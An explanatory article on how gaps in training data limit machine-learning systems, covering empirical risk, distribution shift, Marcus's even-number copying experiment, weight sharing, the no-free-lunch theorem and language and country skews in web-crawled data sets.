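# How the contents of training data limit what an AI system can handle

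## How a system learns from examples

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out a rule from examples, instead of a programmer writing it. To build a program that recognises cats, engineers collect photographs, label each one "cat" or "no cat", and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence, from spam filters to chatbots, is built with some version of this procedure.

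Every collection of examples leaves something out. A program trained on one can do very well on cases like its examples but badly on the cases they left out, often with no outward sign of trouble. This happens because of the arithmetic of training, which is simple enough to follow on a very small case.

### Weights, loss and training

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, the model rent = w × area estimates a flat's monthly rent from its floor area and has one weight, w. The training set is the collection of examples the system learns from. Here it contains two flats, one of 50 square metres that rents for 1,000 euros and one of 80 square metres that rents for 1,600 euros.

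Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far an answer is from the right one. A common choice is the squared difference. With w = 10, the model estimates 500 and 800 euros, and the two squared errors average 445,000. With w = 11, the average falls to 360,450. So the training program raises w, checks again, and keeps making small changes as long as they lower the average, until the loss reaches zero at w = 20 and training ends.

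Larger models work the same way with more weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) builds one that sorts small grey pictures of clothing into ten categories. Each picture has 784 pixels, and the model has a weight for every pairing of pixel and category, plus ten constants, for a total of 7,850 adjustable numbers. The training set holds 60,000 pictures. The program reads them in small batches of, say, 64, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves it a little that way. Large language models have billions of weights but use the same basic step.

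Write x<sub>i</sub> for the input of the i-th example, y<sub>i</sub> for its right answer, f<sub>w</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) for the answer that the model gives with weights w, and ℓ for the loss on one example. The average loss over n examples is then

$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call the average loss over the training set the empirical risk. Builders use it as a substitute for the average loss over every case the model will ever meet, which they want to minimize but cannot calculate. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a paper on medical prediction, explains that they would need to have seen all possible patients to do so.

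The sum covers only the n training examples, so a case outside them adds no term and has no direct influence on the weights. Training would produce the same weights whatever the right answer to that case was. The model still gives an answer. For a house of 300 square metres, the rent model predicts 6,000 euros, based entirely on two small flats. That may be about right, but if big houses rent for less per square metre, it is too high, and no example in the training set could have corrected it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that minimising the average loss by definition leaves open how well a model performs on data from elsewhere, because the average covers only data from the original source.

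### What a test set measures

A low loss on the training set proves little by itself, since a model with enough weights can memorise its examples. Builders therefore hold some examples back from training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. In the clothing example, the test set is 10,000 further pictures that the model never trains on. The model's accuracy is the share of these pictures that it sorts correctly.

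This catches memorisation, but the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, often by a random draw from one pile, so a kind of case that is missing from the pile is missing from both sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Suppose such a model gets 98% of its daytime test images right, and one in five of the images it sees in use is taken at night. With that same test score, its accuracy in use could be anywhere from 78.4%, if it fails on every night image, to 98.4%, if it gets them all right.

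How a model treats unfamiliar cases can depend partly on accident. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of model repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random starting values. The resulting models scored about equally on test data from the same source as the training data, but performed differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. The researchers found this pattern in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A builder therefore cannot use ordinary test scores to tell which of these models will handle unfamiliar cases well.

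### Distribution, coverage and shift

Two terms, distribution and coverage, make the phrase "cases like the training set" more exact. Suppose a model learns from a city vet's records, in which 60 of every 100 animals are dogs, 35 are cats and 5 are rabbits. The distribution is how often each kind of case occurs. Coverage is whether a kind of case occurs at all, so these records cover rabbits but not sheep.

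A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the system receives in use. If the model moves to a practice that treats mostly cats, the distribution has shifted, but every patient is still of a kind found in the training set. If it moves to a farming district, a sheep would be an out-of-distribution case, which is a case of a kind that the training set never or almost never contained. Some researchers use "out-of-distribution" more loosely. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it to any test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data, which would include the data from the cat practice.

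In all of these moves, the inputs change but the right answers for them stay the same. A sick cat is still sick at a different practice, and a pedestrian is still a pedestrian after dark. This is called covariate shift. The right answers can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is usually called concept shift. If rents double across a city, last year's examples become wrong for every flat in it, and adding examples from a wider range of last year's flats would not fix the problem.

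Coverage matters more than the exact proportions because the probability of any given answer is arbitrary outside the support of the training distribution, as Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The support is the region the distribution covers. A point belongs to it if every region around that point, however small, has a probability above zero. Two theories may fit every flat in the training set perfectly but give different rents for 300-square-metre houses, such as 6,000 euros and 3,000 euros. More flats of 50 and 80 square metres would not show which theory is right.

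Settling the question takes either data from the missing region or an assumption. Chen and Xia's remedy uses some of each. They pair cases from the place of use with training cases, mostly ones with similar inputs, and measure how much the right answers differ within the pairs. The resulting bound on error holds if the model's answers do not change too abruptly between similar inputs. This is a sensible way to measure a shift, but it requires labelled examples from the place of use, which a builder with a gap in the data tends to lack.

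### Three things called "bias"

Much of the public argument about training data uses the word "bias", but people often mean different things by it. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) surveyed its uses and found many meanings, some of which contradict each other. Three of these meanings matter for gaps in training data.

A data set is skewed when its make-up differs from that of the cases the system handles in use. An error gap is a difference in error rate between groups of people or kinds of cases. Inductive bias is a learner's built-in tendency to favor some rules over others that fit the examples equally well.

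The last of these is the least familiar, but a learner cannot do without it. As Hellström and colleagues note, infinitely many functions match any given data set perfectly. A straight line passes through the two flats in the rent example, and so does a curve that wiggles between them and then rises to a million euros at 300 square metres. Both have zero loss, so the learner needs some other basis for choosing between them.

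Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how a choice of this kind can work. He takes a formula with many powers of x in it, which could trace almost any curve, and adds to the loss a penalty that grows steeply with the power:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_{j} \gamma^{\,j} w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

where w<sub>j</sub> is the weight on the j-th power of x. If the examples fall on a straight line, many settings of the weights fit them perfectly, and the straight line wins because it incurs the lowest penalty. Wilson calls this a soft bias, since the model can still bend where the examples require it. A hard bias rules the other curves out altogether. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) has the standard illustration: fit a straight line to data that really follow y = x², and the model stays inaccurate however much data it gets. Wilson makes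 a good case for the soft kind. Still, examples can overrule a preference only where there are examples. Outside coverage the preference decides alone.

Data skew, an error gap between groups and inductive bias can each occur without the other two. A lopsided data set that no one has yet used for training has skew but no error gap or inductive bias. A web form that rejects two-letter surnames fails people called Ng or Wu and hardly anyone else. This is an error gap, but no training data or learning is involved. A straight-line model fitted to perfectly representative measurements of y = x² has a harmful inductive bias, even though the data aren't skewed and there are no groups to compare.

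Skew in the training data and gaps in error between groups go together less closely than one might expect. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training set but kept the group in the test set. They then measured the gap between groups in how often the model predicted yes for people whose correct answer was yes. On Folktables, an employment data set, the gap was 5 percentage points both when the smaller ethnic group was present (about 11% of the data) and when it was entirely absent. Presumably much the same rule held for everyone, so a model could learn it from the majority alone.

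Only two of the eight comparisons by Ceccon and colleagues showed a significant widening of the gap between groups. On an income data set called Adult, the gap between men and women grew from 8 points to 21 when the training set contained no women, and on a set of chest X-rays it grew from 1 to 6. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overrates the importance of under-representation. They may well be right for tables of facts about people, which made up six of the eight comparisons. The other two used medical images, and since the gap widened significantly in one of them, they seem to be weak evidence for the same conclusion about images.

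The same experiments also produced a large gap without any skew. In the Adult data, slightly more than half of the records are of unmarried people, and the training and test sets were random samples from the same source. Among people who earned over $50,000, the model correctly identified married people 36 percentage points more often than unmarried people. Only about 7% of the unmarried people in the data earned that much, against 45% of the married, and a model that relies on such patterns will tend to miss the exceptions. The choice of rule also matters. In a hiring example from *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), two dividing lines through the same applicants have the same overall accuracy, but only one is equally accurate for both groups.

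### Four kinds of gap

A training set can fail to represent the world in at least four ways, and fixing one may not fix another.

- A feature never seen: some property of the input never varied in training. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes a model that learned from pictures of people who all had black hair and became less confident in its predictions when everyone's hair was grey. A small network that learned to copy even numbers and then failed on odd ones had a gap of this kind.
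- A category never seen: the right answer is missing from the list of possible answers. The clothing model divides 100% of its confidence among ten kinds of garment, so a picture of an umbrella comes out as some kind of garment.
- A group seen too rarely: the cases are present, but they carry little weight in the average. If 50 of 10,000 voice recordings come from speakers with a strong regional accent, a model can fail on all 50 and still score 99.5%. Unequal errors in face recognition are the best-known example.
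- A combination never seen: each part is familiar and the pairing is new. Hellström and colleagues mention a data set in which every snowmobile stands on snow. A model can learn to look for the snow, and then it has trouble with a snowmobile indoors.

Researchers also classify these problems in other ways, and they sometimes use the same name for different things. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between inputs and answers, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it for new categories. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also list four basic types, but they treat rare categories as a separate type and leave out categories that never occur. They trained more than 10,000 models on 12 data sets and found that existing repair methods helped with some of their types but not others. They also found that several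 types can occur in the same data set. One set of 338,134 chest X-rays had three of the four, and its smallest group made up 0.2% of the images.

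## Why a network trained on even numbers fails on odd ones

The copying network mentioned above comes from a dispute about the human mind. In the 1990s many psychologists modelled thinking with neural networks, which are built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on the total, often after squeezing it into a fixed range. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) set out to show that the networks then in use could not learn a kind of rule that people pick up at once.

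Marcus tested whether a network could learn to copy its input. He wrote each number as ten binary digits, so that six is 0000000110 and seven is 0000000111. Even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1. The network had ten input units and ten output units, one for each digit, with a layer of ten "hidden" units between them. Marcus trained it only on even numbers and then gave it odd ones. When the input was ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. It still failed when he changed the size of the training steps, the order of the examples, and the number of hidden units and layers.

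Unlike the network, people extend the pattern to odd numbers. Marcus showed adults a list of five-digit even numbers, each paired with itself, and when he asked what should go with 11111, they consistently answered 11111. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), has a four-digit version in which 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 each go with themselves and the reader has to complete 1111. Almost everyone answers 1111, though 1110 fits the examples equally well because every output in them ends in 0. The testing was informal and Marcus gives no figures, but few readers will doubt the result.

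### What happens to the last digit during training

Five digits and a network without a hidden layer are enough to show why training goes wrong. Every input digit connects to every output, which makes 25 weights. Write x<sub>i</sub> for the i-th input digit, w<sub>ij</sub> for the weight from that digit to the j-th output, and y<sub>j</sub> for the output itself:

$$y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_{ij}\,x_i$$

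If the loss is the squared difference, the training program changes each weight after an example by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_j - y_j)\,x_i$$

where t<sub>j</sub> is the right digit and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The change is the output's error times the input. Marcus's network has an extra factor in the error term, because its units squeeze their totals into the range from 0 to 1, but the multiplication by the input is the same.

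Suppose the example is six, 00110, and the weights into the last output from the third, fourth and fifth digits start at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The last output is then 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. It should be 0, so the error is −0.5. With η = 0.1, the weights from the third and fourth digits each fall by 0.05. The weight from the fifth digit changes by 0.1 × (−0.5) × 0 = 0. The fifth digit is 0 in every even number, so training never changes any of the five weights that lead from it.

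Every training example pushes the last output toward 0, because its right answer is always 0. By the end of training, its weights from the first four digits are close to 0. Each of the other four outputs has a weight of 1 from its own digit and 0 from the other three.

Suppose the trained network receives eleven, 01011, and the five untouched weights from the last digit are 0.05, −0.10, 0.02, −0.03 and 0.10.

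| Output | From the first four digits | From the last digit | Total | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4th | 1 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 5th | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The answer is 01010, or ten. The network would give a final 1 only if the last of those starting weights happened to be above 0.5.

Hidden layers do not help, for two reasons that Marcus draws from the training equations. First, the weights leading out of an input do not change while that input is 0, however many layers follow it. Second, the weights feeding an output change based only on that output's error, so learning to copy the first four digits does not help the network copy the fifth.

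*Relations between Variables* reports a test of whether the network fails only because one input unit has never been switched on. Marcus built a network with an extra input that set whether it should copy a four-digit binary number or invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all 16 numbers and then to copy only the even ones. The network still could not copy 1111, even though every digit had taken both values many times in training. So it matters which task the examples of a feature belong to, and a training set can contain plenty of odd numbers but none in the copying examples.

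### Sharing weights between positions

In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) ran the five-digit version on two networks that had no hidden layer. They trained both on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and counted an answer as correct only if all five digits were correct. Over 100 runs with different random starting weights, both networks copied every even number. On the 16 odd numbers, the ordinary, fully connected network averaged 12% correct and the other averaged 100%. The 12% probably comes from the kind of luck just described, in runs where the untrained weights started at helpful values.

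The successful network shares its weights, which means that one small set of weights serves every position. Suppose each output depends only on the digit in its own position and the digits on either side:

$$y_j = a\,x_{j-1} + b\,x_j + c\,x_{j+1}$$

with the same a, b and c for all five outputs, and with a missing neighbour at either end counted as 0. There are now three weights instead of 25. To copy 00100, the third output must be 1, so b has to be 1. The second and fourth outputs must be 0, so c and a have to be 0. A single even number therefore settles all three weights. At the last position b is still 1, because it is the same weight, and the network copies 01011 as 01011 without ever having met a number that ends in 1.

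Image recognition had long relied on this design, called a convolutional layer. The network applies the same weights across the whole picture, so if it learns to detect a dog in the lower right corner, it can also detect one in the upper left. Mitchell and Bowers point out that the design is almost two decades older than Marcus's challenge.

The shared network does better because it can represent fewer functions. The fully connected network can compute everything the shared network can, as well as other functions such as "copy four digits and put 0 in the fifth". The shared network cannot represent this rule because the rule treats one position differently from the others. The same restriction means that the three weights above could never learn to reverse a string, since the first output would have to depend on the last digit.

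In a second task, Mitchell and Bowers used three-word sequences of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga", or ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The networks trained on 32 sequences and then had to classify four made entirely of new words. Sharing weights between positions would not help with new words, so Mitchell and Bowers shared them between words. For each word, the network receives three numbers that record the positions where it occurs. In "wo fe wo", the word "wo" gets 1, 0, 1, and a set of weights that responds to 1, 0, 1 detects the ABA pattern whatever the word is. This network scored 100% on the new sequences, while the unconstrained network scored 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

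These experiments disprove the old assumption that a neural network can handle a new item only if that item shares features with the training examples. But in both tasks, Mitchell and Bowers worked out what stays the same when the items change and built it in, so the experiments do not show a network finding the right kind of sharing for itself.

### How the encoding of inputs matters

How the numbers are encoded matters as much as how the network's weights are arranged. Marcus notes that a single input unit could represent the whole number and connect to a single output through one weight, which gives y = wx, the same formula as the rent model. Training on 2 and 4 brings w to 1, and the model then gives 7 for 7. The lack of odd numbers in the training set does no harm here because no input unit stands for oddness. But this design also limits the model, which, as *Relations between Variables*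 points out, could never learn arbitrary pairings, such as the names and telephone numbers in a directory.

A related rule is whether two things are identical. Suppose AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones. Most people will say at once that YY is good and YZ is bad, but many learning programs cannot. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) gave a first version of a proof of this, and *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) gave a fuller one.

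Let D be a training set that doesn't contain the letters Y or Z, and let L(D, w) be the score that a learner trained on D gives to the word w. Let τ swap Y and Z in the second position of a word and change nothing else, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The proof needs two conditions.

1. The swap leaves the training set as it was: τ(D) = D. This holds because D has no Y or Z.
2. The learner is indifferent to the swap. If someone applies it to the training set and to the test word, the score stays the same: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

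It follows that

$$L(D, YZ) = L(\tau(D), \tau(YY)) = L(D, YY)$$

The learner gives both words the same score, so it cannot tell the good one from the bad one.

Whether the second condition holds depends on how letters are turned into numbers. In one-hot encoding, each letter is a row of 26 numbers, with a 1 in its own place and 0s elsewhere. The swap then only exchanges two inputs, which an ordinary network with random starting weights does not systematically treat differently. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove that the condition holds for such networks on average over the random starts, with any number of layers. It also holds if the letters are vectors of length one at right angles to each other.

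The proof fails if letters share features. In one set of experiments, each letter switched on three of the 26 inputs at random, so Y and Z each shared inputs with letters in the training set. Over 40 trials, ordinary networks partly succeeded, giving YY and ZZ higher average scores than YZ and ZY. The scores showed no pattern with the other two encodings. Tupper and Shahriari had found the same lack of pattern with one-hot letters, where YY and ZZ scored about 0.3 and AA close to 1. Adding a second and third hidden layer made no difference.

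Brugiapaglia and colleagues also state a theorem for recurrent networks, which read the letters one after the other through the same weights. The recurrent networks they tested failed on one-hot letters, but the theorem seems too broad, because a network of the form they describe could subtract the processed second letter from the processed first one. The result would be zero for YY whatever the weights are, and almost never zero for YZ.

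Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, trained networks to decide whether two strings of 0s and 1s were equal. Ordinary networks scored between 48% and 55% on new pairs, for strings of 2 to 100 digits, where chance is 50%. The score rose to 100% with added units that compute the difference between corresponding digits and feed it in alongside the hidden layer. More training data helped much less, and the ordinary network stayed at or below 68% even when trained on 95% of the available pairs. The added units were much less useful for recognising a reversed string, where they reached only 58%.

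### Labelling numbers odd or even

Suppose the network has to label numbers "odd" or "even" instead of copying them, and again trains only on even numbers. Every training example is labeled "even", so a model that answers "even" for every input has zero loss, and further training does not correct it.

In the simplest case, the network's output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the number's binary digits, with 1 meaning "even" and 0 meaning "odd". A constant of 1 and weights of 0 fit every training example perfectly. Only the last digit determines whether a number is even, but that digit is 0 in every training example, so training never changes its weight. With all the weights at 0, the network outputs 1 for seven, exactly as it does for an even number.

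Weight sharing does not help with the labelling task, because no training example has the answer "odd". It helps with the copying task because the first four positions contain examples of what to do with a 1, which sharing carries over to the fifth. A person who had never heard of odd numbers would do little better at the labelling task. If the list of possible labels left out "odd", no setting of the weights could produce it. Adding a few odd numbers to the training set would make a large difference. If 00110 is labelled "even" and 00111 is labelled "odd", the two examples differ only in the last digit, so training has to put some weight on that digit.

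### What Marcus concluded, and what his critics replied

Marcus concluded that the mind must have some machinery for variables, which are placeholders like the x in f(x) = x that can take any value. His reason was that people extend rules like copying to any new item, while networks that train each weight separately cannot. Weights that copy every digit do exist, so his claim is about what a network learns in training, not what it can represent. He also allowed that memory or motor skills might work without such machinery. In *Relations between Variables* he adds that "there is no flaw in the training algorithm itself", since the chance of a final 1 in the training examples is zero.

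The psychologist Jeff Elman, who had designed one of the networks that Marcus criticised, replied in a 1998 paper, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He called the failure entirely appropriate and compared it to the way cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes fail to develop the brain cells that respond to them. Infants in a laboratory may seem to cope with new stimuli, but they have met the features of those stimuli many times elsewhere, whereas a network has usually been exposed only to its training set.

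Elman also showed that networks can handle some cases missing from their training data. He trained one to predict the next word in sentences where "boy" was never the object of a verb. After 10,000 training trials, it still predicted "boy" as a possible word after "the girl talks to". The word had appeared in the same places as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob" in other sentences, and the network had learned to represent all four similarly.

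Marcus answered that this is an easier problem. Many words can follow "talks to", so the network only has to put "boy" in a class it already knows, while copying needs a new answer for each new input. He also has a good counterexample to the appeal to experience. People who see W X H become H X W will turn S O C into C O S, and they can do the same with squiggles that are not letters.

Even so, people rely on a lot of prior knowledge to solve these puzzles. Mitchell and Bowers imagine disguising the copying task by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols and shuffling the output positions, so that the correct output for !h*7@ is 8j?:y. Nobody could guess the output for a symbol they hadn't seen. People can solve the original task because they see that input positions correspond to output positions and that a 1 is the same symbol in every position. Weight sharing gives a network this knowledge.

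Marcus had considered something very similar in 1998, a small copier that moves along the string one digit at a time. He agreed that it would work, but counted it as symbol manipulation in another form, since it amounts to the instruction "copy this digit, then go on to the next". So the later experiments leave his claim about separately trained weights standing and refute only the broader claim that neural networks as such cannot do this. Much of what remains is an argument about what deserves the name of a rule. (In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus describes the experiment as an early case of distribution shift and extends the point to large language models, which is a separate question.)

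### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes explain failures like this one with the "no free lunch" theorem, which is about how much any learner can do with cases it has not seen. David Wolpert published the first version in the 1990s. As Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates it, for any two learning algorithms A and B and any training set d,

$$\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, A) = \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, B)$$

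Here Φ is the expected loss on inputs outside the training set, and the average covers all possible rules linking inputs to answers, weighted equally. The theorem also requires a suitable loss, such as the number of wrong answers. For yes-or-no questions, every learner then averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen inputs.

In the copying task, the training set contains the 16 even numbers and none of the 16 odd ones. The last digit of the output could be 0 or 1 for each odd number, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 ways to extend the rule to the odd numbers, including true copying and always answering 0. For any one odd number, half of these have a 1. Averaged over all of them, a learner therefore gets 8 of the 16 right whether it always answers 1, always answers 0 or flips a coin.

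The theorem does not imply that all learners are equally good in practice, because nothing suggests that all rules are equally likely in the world, and Wolpert says no one should read the theorem as advocating that assumption. For a learner to do well, the world must be orderly in a way that suits that learner. Wolpert gives the example of a scientist who tries several algorithms on held-out data and picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible rules, this does as well as picking the best. Nobody would work that way, so everyone who trusts a test set is assuming something about the world, and Wolpert says no one has ever stated that assumption formally.

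Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, suggest that one kind of learner can serve many real problems largely because real data is simple and neural networks favour simplicity. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most one random string of 0s and 1s in 512 has a program ten or more digits shorter than the string itself. Real data sets compress far better, and neural networks seem to favour simple patterns too. Even untrained language models, with random weights, assign higher probability to simple sequences. This is a good argument, and Goldblum and colleagues rightly distinguish the no free lunch theorem from failures on out-of-distribution cases. The theorem shows that every learner does badly on some problems, but it gives no reason to expect trouble with odd numbers in particular.

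Preferring the simpler rule does not settle the copying task either, because which rule is simpler depends on how the learner is built. In English, "copy every digit" is shorter than "copy every digit but the last and write 0 there". In the fully connected five-digit network, copying every digit takes five weights of 1 and the other rule takes only four, so a penalty on large weights would favour the wrong rule. The network with shared weights needs only one weight to copy every digit and cannot represent the other rule.

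Marcus also trained his fully connected ten-digit network on all 1,024 numbers, odd and even, and it learned to copy them without difficulty. A network that shares its weights can copy odd numbers even when trained only on even ones. The failure on odd numbers therefore requires both training examples that omit one value of a digit and an inductive bias that leads the network to the wrong rule for that value.

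## How gaps get into a data set, by accident and on purpose

Marcus left the odd numbers out deliberately, so he knew exactly what his training set lacked. Most builders know much less about theirs. A photograph reaches a training set only if someone took it, put it where a collector could find it and attached words the collector could use. It can still be removed when the data is cleaned. Each of these steps favours some pictures over others, even if nobody means to leave anything out.

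### Selection as a change in probability

Write P(x) for the probability of a case x among the cases that the system will meet in use, and c for the event that someone collected the case. The training set follows P(x | c), the probability of x given that someone collected it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(x \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c)}\,P(x)$$

The fraction is the chance of collecting this kind of case divided by the average chance over all cases. If it equals 1 for every x, the training set has the same distribution as the cases in use. If it equals 3 for some x, that kind of case is three times as common in the training set as it is in use. If P(c | x) is 0, the case lies outside the support, and collecting more data in the same way will never add it.

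A case usually has to pass several steps to get into a data set, and its overall chance of getting in is the product of its chances at each step. Suppose a model has to recognise kitchen stoves, 10,000 of them in cities and 10,000 in villages.

| Stage | City stoves | Village stoves | Village share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stoves | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Someone put a picture online | 5,000 | 1,000 | 17% |
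| The picture has an English caption | 3,000 | 200 | 6% |
| A quality filter kept it | 1,500 | 80 | 5% |

A city stove ends up almost 19 times as likely to be in the data as a village stove. But the last step keeps 50% of one kind and 40% of the other, so it would look fairly harmless to an engineer who checked only that step.

Whether a case is collected can also depend on its correct answer, which distorts the relation between inputs and answers as well as the proportions of cases. Suppose 100 moles look alike in photographs and 10 of them are cancerous. Doctors send a mole to the laboratory if the patient reports bleeding, which the photograph does not show. They send all 10 cancerous moles and 30 harmless ones, and only those 40 get a confirmed label and enter the training set. There, 25% of such moles are cancerous, against 10% in the clinic, so the model learns the wrong risk despite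 having many examples. If x is the photograph, y is the diagnosis and c means that the case was collected, P(y | x, c) equals P(y | x) only if, among cases with the same x, the chance of collection does not depend on y.

### From the world to the file

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a free copy of part of the web about once a month. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. The crawler copies only web pages, so the archive excludes whatever people only say aloud or keep on paper. It also misses pages it can't reach by following links from its starting list of addresses. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can forbid copying, and it limits the load it puts on any one site. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented as a result.

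Image data sets are often built from pictures whose licences make them convenient to use. Open Images, which Google researchers released in 2016, has about 9 million pictures, and it includes only those whose owners had chosen a Creative Commons licence. Search tools also affect which pictures are collected. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures from their own communities through web search. Web search relies partly on image classifiers, so pictures that existing classifiers handle badly were harder to find. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which suggests that their test was, if anything, too easy.

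The recording format loses things as well. A camera exposed for a bright sky records a dark animal in front of it as a patch with little detail. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cut the accompanying text at 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). An object 20 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide then shrinks to about one pixel, so it is effectively missing from the data set even though the picture is still there.

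Collection also has to stop at some point, and an early stop mostly costs rare cases. If a kind of case makes up a share p of what arrives, and a collector takes n cases at random, the chance of getting none is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

A collection of 100,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing a case that occurs once in 100,000. With a million examples, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Even 10 billion pictures may be too few for some purposes. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion different pairs of picture and text, and another on ten passes through 10 billion pairs, so that both did the same amount of training. They tested how well each model could tell where a photograph of a household scene came from, given ten examples per place. The model trained on 100 billion different pairs was right 41.7% of the time, and the other was right 35.9% of the time.

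A data set also leaves out anything that first appeared after collection ended. A set of chest X-rays that closed in 2018 includes no patients with COVID-19, however large it is.

### Countries, languages and skin tones

Shankar and colleagues made the best-known count of where training pictures come from. The count is now old, but the collections it covers, Open Images and ImageNet, shaped a decade of image recognition. ImageNet held 14 million pictures in its 2011 release. The researchers inferred each picture's country from web addresses and surrounding text. In Open Images, more than 32% of the pictures they could place came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. In ImageNet, the American share was about 45%. China supplied 1% of each collection and India about 2%.

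The United States then had a little over 4% of the world's people, and China and India had about 18% each. For a model meant to serve everyone equally, the fraction in Bayes' rule is therefore around 10 for American pictures in ImageNet, about 1/9 for Indian ones and 1/18 for Chinese ones. These figures are rough because Shankar and colleagues could locate only about 2 million of the 9 million Open Images pictures, and a smaller share of ImageNet, and the pictures with usable clues may not be typical. Still, only a very odd pattern among the rest would reverse the result.

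Newer collections are thousands of times larger. Wang and colleagues counted languages instead of countries in theirs, but language only roughly indicates where a page comes from, since many English pages come from India or Nigeria. For text, Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* gives each language's share of a 2026 Common Crawl archive, counting each page under its main language.

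| Language | Share | Data set |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | Pictures with text, Wang and colleagues |
| Japanese | 8.8% | Pictures with text, Wang and colleagues |
| Hindi | 0.267% | Pictures with text, Wang and colleagues |
| Swahili | 0.046% | Pictures with text, Wang and colleagues |
| Telugu | 0.036% | Pictures with text, Wang and colleagues |
| Maori | 0.001% | Pictures with text, Wang and colleagues |
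| Gujarati | 0.0127% | Web pages, Common Crawl |
| Amharic | 0.0046% | Web pages, Common Crawl |

Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers, roughly 0.8% of humanity, but its share of the pages is about 60 times smaller. 122 language codes each have less than 0.1% of the pages. Keenable's automated, preliminary estimate is that these languages have about 1.7 billion native speakers.

It is harder to say whether the crawl misrepresents the web or the web misrepresents the world, because estimates of how much of the web is in English differ. English was the language of 49.7% of websites in June 2026, according to W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technology, while Spanish and German had about 6% each. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, found that only 22% of the pages on the million most visited sites are in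 English. The first figure is a share of sites and the second is a share of pages. A site that offers the same pages in 20 languages may count as one English website, even though most of its pages are in other languages. Pages matter more than sites for a language model, so the lower figure seems the better guide, at least for popular sites.

The tools that do the counting also have gaps. Common Crawl's language detector can identify 160 languages, according to Vaughan, an engineer there. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *DCAD-2000*, gathered text in 2,282 languages, though only 155 of these had a high or medium amount. A page in a language the detector can't identify gets a wrong label or none, so a builder who selects text by language will lose it. The foundation has tried to widen the crawl by collecting more starting addresses, and by 2025 volunteers had contributed more than 4,700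 for pages in languages other than English. That is a tiny number compared with 2 billion pages, but each address can lead the crawler to many more.

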